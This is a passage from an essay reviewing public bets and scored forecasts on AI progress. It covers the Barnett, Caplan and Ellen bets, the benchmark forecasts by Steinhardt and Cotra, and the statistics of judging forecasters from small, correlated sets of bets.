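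He also bet twice on a much smaller problem, the endgame of rook and pawn against rook. In 1974 he bet the programmers of CHAOS, another chess program, $100 that they couldn't make a computer play it perfectly within a year. They paid up the next year and admitted that the task was so hard they hadn't been able to start. In 1977 he made a similar bet on the same endgame with Vladimir Arlazarov, who worked on the Soviet program Kaissa, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka. He lost about a year later, and said he had been "rather greedy".

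### Seven milestones by 2026

In April 2022, a forum post claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied by offering to bet up to $1,000 against fast progress. They listed seven milestones and proposed two bets that at most one would happen, the first by the start of 2026 at even odds and the second by the start of 2030 at 3:1 in their favour. Tomás B. took the first bet for $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, risking $1,500 to win $500.

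Barnett reviewed the seven later that year and was shocked at how poor his reasoning had been on almost all of them.

| Milestone | Barnett's view in hindsight |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | Guessing already earns 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run with over 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion worth of hardware | Computing had been doubling every six months, which would be enough |
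| Over 90% on MATH, a set of contest problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems only require plugging numbers into known methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, at the first attempt | A program could pass the tests without being correct |
| A gold medal at the IMO | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher at near-human speed | Still probably right |
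| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | The technology was already quite good, and most drivers cover more than that in a lifetime |

The MATH milestone is the most instructive. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of the problems as difficult, and on a record score of only 6.9%. When a new model did far better in the summer of 2022, he downloaded the problems and found that many were easy. He also found that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, which was a small model even then. He could have learned most of this in April by spending an hour with the data. He then lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030.

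He and Besiroglu also made the bet harder for themselves by allowing only one milestone. Suppose each of the seven had an independent 20% chance of happening by 2026. The chance of at least two is then

1 − 0.8⁷ − 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 42%

If each milestone has a 25% chance, the figure is 56%. So those betting on slow progress could have been right to doubt every milestone and still have had the worse side of an even bet. In practice the milestones would tend to arrive together, which changes these figures but still leaves them with the worse side.

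Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, nearly three years early. He explained that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, and both men paid. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out unexpectedly well.

No one appears to have drawn up a formal tally when the deadline came. A reader wrote three years later that all the benchmark and maths milestones had been met, but the two "real world" ones, the dishwasher and the car, had not. The IMO result by itself meets one milestone, since the bet didn't require developers to publish the model. In February 2025, before the IMO medal, traders on Manifold gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 2% chance of winning the 2030 one.

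Losing the 2026 bet should count quite a lot against them, and Barnett agreed. The 2030 bet is different because Barnett wrote when he made it that he thought he had a more than 50% chance of losing. He took it because, at 3:1 odds, he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. If he gave himself a 40% chance, his expected gain was 0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500 = $300. It would therefore be wrong to score him as having predicted slow progress to 2030.

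Several readers had complained at the time that the offer didn't contradict the post it answered. A person who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no obvious reason to accept a bet that needs a 50% or 75% chance of winning. Barnett replied that his milestones fell well short of AGI, so that person ought to think them much more likely than 30%. The result supports him on this point, because AI reached several of the milestones while he still expected no radical change for decades. After conceding, he said his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition from about 2070 to 2047.

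### Six economics exams

While he was losing that bet, Barnett made another, with Bryan Caplan, this time betting on fast AI progress. In January 2023 Caplan had given ChatGPT's answers to his labour economics midterm 31 out of 100, a D. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and saw no reason to think AI would be different.

*AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) gives the terms of Caplan's bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, one attempt each, and grade them as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace an exam with an older one if he finds it flawed or unfairly graded. The choice of referee is fairly generous to Barnett, because Tabarrok had told Caplan that existing AI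 could already beat most of their students. Barnett paid his $500 in advance, and at 5% interest it would have grown to about $670. If a win returns his stake along with Caplan's $500, he gets $1,000, so he needed to be about 67% sure of winning to break even on average. Caplan's heirs also keep the $500 if either man dies.

Three months after the D, GPT-4 took the same exam. Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest in the class. Barnett had run the exam separately, trying to grade as strictly as Caplan, and his *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* reports a score of 66, also an A. Caplan suspected at first that his own blog post, which included model answers, was in the training data, so he tried GPT-4 on an exam for a course he had never taught before. His *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets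 an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the top mark.

Caplan had written down what he would have expected: a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mixture of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five is 7/64, or about 11%. So Caplan must have thought he had roughly an 89% chance of winning. After the first A, he put it at 10–15%. This matches a model that gets an A on about nine exams in ten:

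0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 89% for Barnett, leaving 11% for Caplan

His odds of winning went from about 8:1 to about 1:7 in one spring because of a single exam, which he graded himself, on a subject he knew very well. Few participants in the debates about AI risk have changed their minds that much.

Caplan declined to concede, since he might still win by luck and inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to pay. In July 2023 he wrote that Barnett seemed likely to beat him. He does not appear to have conceded since, and the bet is formally open until 2029. Manifold's traders gave him a 7% chance of winning in February 2025. His remaining chance presumably depends on his own marking of the exams. One reader of the second exam thought he had docked GPT-4 points on a question about universal basic income for disagreeing with his politics.

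### A crash that had to be enormous

Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, describe a bet from the spring of 2025 in which neither man took the fast side. Both expected AI to develop more gradually than forecasts of AGI in 2027 suggest. Ellen thought AI companies were spending too much on data centres to run products that competitors could easily copy, and that a crash by 2029 was likely. Abramovitch thought customers would go on paying. Ellen wins $25,000 if at least two of these happen by the end of 2026, and otherwise pays $5,000:

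- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

The odds imply a probability of one in six. Ellen initially put the probability at about a quarter and Abramovitch put it at about 4%, so each expected a profit. After further thought, Ellen lowered his estimate to one in eight. At that probability he expected to lose $1,250 (0.125 × $25,000 − 0.875 × $5,000), but he kept to the bet.

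OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13.1 billion, eight times the threshold. Anthropic's annualized sales rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $9 billion at the end. By early 2026 both companies had presumably also passed the thresholds for that year, so a later collapse would have come too late to affect the bet. Nvidia's condition couldn't decide the bet alone, and Abramovitch asked for payment.

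The result is very weak evidence about whether the AI boom was sound, because the bet paid Ellen only if subscriptions collapsed, and he thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment while subscriptions held up. The two had considered measuring investment directly, through venture capital deals, Anthropic's valuation or the share of new start-ups that were AI companies, but they found a flaw in each measure. For instance, a company might raise a small extra round for its own reasons, and executives resist a lower valuation as homeowners resist selling at a loss. Ellen also wanted long odds, and had to accept extreme conditions to get them.

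AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The trouble that the pessimistic bettor thought most likely may therefore have arrived before the bet's deadline, but someone who read only the result would conclude that he was wrong.

### Forecasts that somebody scored

A settled bet usually shows only who won. Forecasting contests provide more information because participants give probabilities or ranges, and a range can turn out to be too narrow as well as too low.

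In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on several benchmarks for each June through 2025. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, far outside what they had thought plausible. Steinhardt concluded that everyone, including him, was underestimating progress, and he joined the next round of forecasting.

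By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's forecasts did well this time. The MATH result was slightly lower than he expected, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was slightly higher, at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus did a little better. Forecasters on Hypermind, a rival platform, again missed MMLU badly. Their median forecast was about 72.5% in July 2022, when Steinhardt calculated that combining two published techniques would give 74.2%.

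He also compared forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with Metaculus forecasts from August 2023, because the tournament's participants had forecast scores for June 2024, which he couldn't yet check. The result should exceed a forecaster's 95th percentile only one time in twenty.

| Group in the tournament | Chance that MATH exceeds the group's 95th percentile | Chance that MMLU does |
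|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| A calibrated group | 5% | 5% |

Superforecasters and experts both look overconfident, superforecasters more so. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, barely above the score a model reached in July 2022, while that stage was under way. Some of the experts may have heard about that model sooner. The comparison also uses another forecast instead of the final scores, and covers only two benchmarks. Still, people chosen for accuracy in other fields did worse here than people who followed AI. That is a reason for caution about the very low probability superforecasters give to AI catastrophe, but it doesn't refute their estimate, because predicting a catastrophe is much less routine than predicting next year's score.

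Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his numbers. He had listed several ways models might improve on MATH, and most of them happened. But he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, and that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respects. His MATH forecast therefore scored well partly because two mistakes cancelled out, which a bet would never have revealed.

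In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher and forecaster, named ten things AI might do by the end of the year, giving half about an 80% chance and the other half about 20%. She scored these predictions on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Subject | 80% forecast | Status | 20% forecast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
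| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a first-rate ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

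In August, Cotra's results were about what a calibrated forecaster would see, although she felt that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with maths well ahead and logistics roughly on track. If her probabilities were right, about four of her first five predictions and one of her second five should come true by December. By August, two or three of the first five had come true, with two more still possible, and arguably one of the second five had. Even if all of the first five come true, that wouldn't show she was too cautious, because five independent predictions at 80% each had a 33% chance of all coming true (0.8⁵).

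The maths row also shows how much the wording leaves open to interpretation. After AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, Cotra first announced that it had reached the milestone in her forecast about a paper. Readers replied that AI still couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper alone. She counted the milestone as met in spirit because she had been thinking mostly of the mathematics, but a trader with money on the other side would have objected.

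### Do slow sides lose on benchmarks and fast sides on the economy?

The first half of this summary, which many people would give, holds up reasonably well for bets made since 2021. In that period, people betting on slower progress have lost every settled bet on a benchmark, a contest or an image test. Steinhardt's forecasters also underestimated progress, at least in the first year.

Part of the reason is that people bet on things they can specify, and those are easier for AI. A benchmark has a clear score, so developers can train towards it, as Cotra says of her own milestones. Benchmarks can also be much easier than their descriptions suggest, as Barnett discovered. But in Levy's bets, the slow side won in 1978 even though the task was clear, because the technology wasn't ready.

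Predictions about AI's economic effects are mostly untested. None of the bets on them has come due, so nobody betting on rapid change has lost one. The growth bets run until 2033, 2043 and 2044, and the unemployment bet can't settle before early 2028. The closest thing to a result is Ellen's loss on a bet that there would be a slump.

There is better evidence that AI has been slower at physical and organisational work than at exams. The dishwasher and the self-driving car were the last of Barnett's milestones to remain unmet, and Cotra said that the wedding was very clearly far off and that she would have heard about the first one. She attributed this to AI agents' weak reliability and judgement. A business would need both before it handed over whole jobs, so the economy might lag behind the benchmarks. But that is an argument about the future, and it doesn't yet count in favour of anyone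 who bet on slow growth.

### Which bets end up in the record

A table of public bets is a poor sample of what people believed, because it includes a bet only if someone stated a view firmly enough to attract a challenge, the two agreed to bet, and one of them wrote about it.

Barnett's 2022 offer led to only two formal bets, although dozens of people on the forum expected AGI soon and saw the post. One reader wondered whether the low uptake revealed what people really believed, while Barnett thought that few had noticed how weak the benchmarks were. If ten people had taken the offer, the fast side's record would look more impressive because it would contain five times as many bets, but nobody's forecasts would have been any better.

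Bettors also choose whom they bet against. Before the exam bet, Caplan had won 24 public bets in a row. If the bets were independent, someone with a 90% chance of winning each would win all 24 only 8% of the time, and someone with a 97% chance would do so about half the time. The streak suggests that he is good at finding people who are badly wrong and getting them to bet, but it doesn't show that his opinions on a new subject are 97% reliable. Luck also helped him win one of the 24, a bet that no large country would leave the European Union by the start of 2020. Britain left on 31 January that year.

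Barnett timed his bet in much the same way, challenging Caplan just after Caplan had published a strong opinion based on one exam. People who lose bets like this one lose partly because their opponent was looking for a mistake.

Counting only settled bets also biases the record towards the fast side, because the fast side can win early while the slow side can win only at the deadline. Suppose 100 bets are made on ten-year milestones, each with a 50% chance of being reached and equally likely to be reached in any year. After five years, the fast side will have won about 25 bets and the other 75 will still be open, so the fast side will have won 100% of the settled bets.

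Concessions make the count even less consistent. In March 2023 Barnett expected to lose his bet with Tomás B. and conceded. That same spring Caplan put the probability of losing his bet with Barnett at 85–90% but did not concede. The first bet is recorded as a win for the side betting on fast progress and the second as open, though the evidence was much the same in each case. A fair count would include every bet due in a chosen period, whether or not it was conceded.

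### How many bets it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Even with a perfect sample, the numbers are small. Suppose Ana gives each of a series of unrelated milestones a 20% chance, and Ben gives each 5%. Every result shifts the credit between them, as with Christiano and Yudkowsky:

- Milestone reached: log₂(0.20/0.05) = 2 bits for Ana
- Milestone missed: log₂(0.95/0.80) ≈ 0.25 bits for Ben

If Ana is right, she gains an average of 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.25, or about 0.20 bits per bet. An onlooker who starts out neutral needs log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, to favour her by 20 to 1, which takes about 21 bets.

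The average result reaches 20 to 1 after 21 bets, but any particular run of 21 may fall short. At least five milestones must come true, which happens only 41% of the time if each has a 20% chance. Ana needs about 50 bets for an 80% chance of reaching 20 to 1. If Ben is right instead, he needs about 32 bets on average, because each missed milestone adds so little evidence in his favor.

The further apart two people's probabilities are, the fewer bets it takes to show who is right. If Ana says 60% and Ben says 20%, and Ana is right, eight bets are enough on average to show it.

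All of this assumes independent bets, and AI milestones are anything but. One better training method can raise scores in maths, programming and exams within the same few months. A rough rule from survey statistics gives the number of independent observations that n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two bets. At a correlation of 0.3, 21 bets count as only 21/7, or three, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, since even infinitely many would count as only 3.3. To lower the correlation, bettors would have to spread their bets over different years and kinds of task, so that a single breakthrough or disappointment can't decide most of them.

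By this standard the public record is tiny, with six settled capabilities bets in 58 years, four of them tied to one olympiad medal. So few bets can count heavily against someone who was very confident, but they can't show whether a person who says 20% is better calibrated than one who says 5%.

### Why survival proves so little

Bets on catastrophe are worse in one respect, because the optimist will win every one that is settled, whether AI is harmless or extremely dangerous. If the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to record the result. A long run of such wins is therefore no evidence of skill. The record has to be judged by how much probability the pessimist had put on a catastrophe by the date in question.

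Humanity's survival so far is usually weak evidence against people who forecast an AI catastrophe. Suppose a pessimist in 2023 gave AI a 3% chance of killing everyone by the end of 2026, with most of the danger coming later, and an optimist gave it 0.1%. Humanity's survival until then favours the optimist by 0.999/0.97, a ratio of 1.03, or 0.04 bits. An onlooker would need about a hundred independent results like this to favour the optimist by 20 to 1, and there is only one world to observe. Each year without a catastrophe therefore adds very little evidence against the pessimists, and only against those who made a forecast for that year.

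The prepaid bets also overlap. If people are still alive in January 2030, Caplan will have won both his $100 bet with Yudkowsky (Caplan 2017) and his later one with Colbourn, and Grilo will have won his own bet two years earlier. These three wins will not be independent, because the same fact decides them all.

Colbourn's bet with Grilo is a stronger test because their forecasts were so far apart. Colbourn put the chance of doom by the deadline at about 50%, while Grilo put it close to zero. If humanity is still here when the money is due in January 2028, an onlooker should double their trust in Grilo relative to Colbourn on this question. That is one bit of evidence, as much as the gold medal provided in Yudkowsky's favor and many times as much as any of the vaguer warnings could provide by then.
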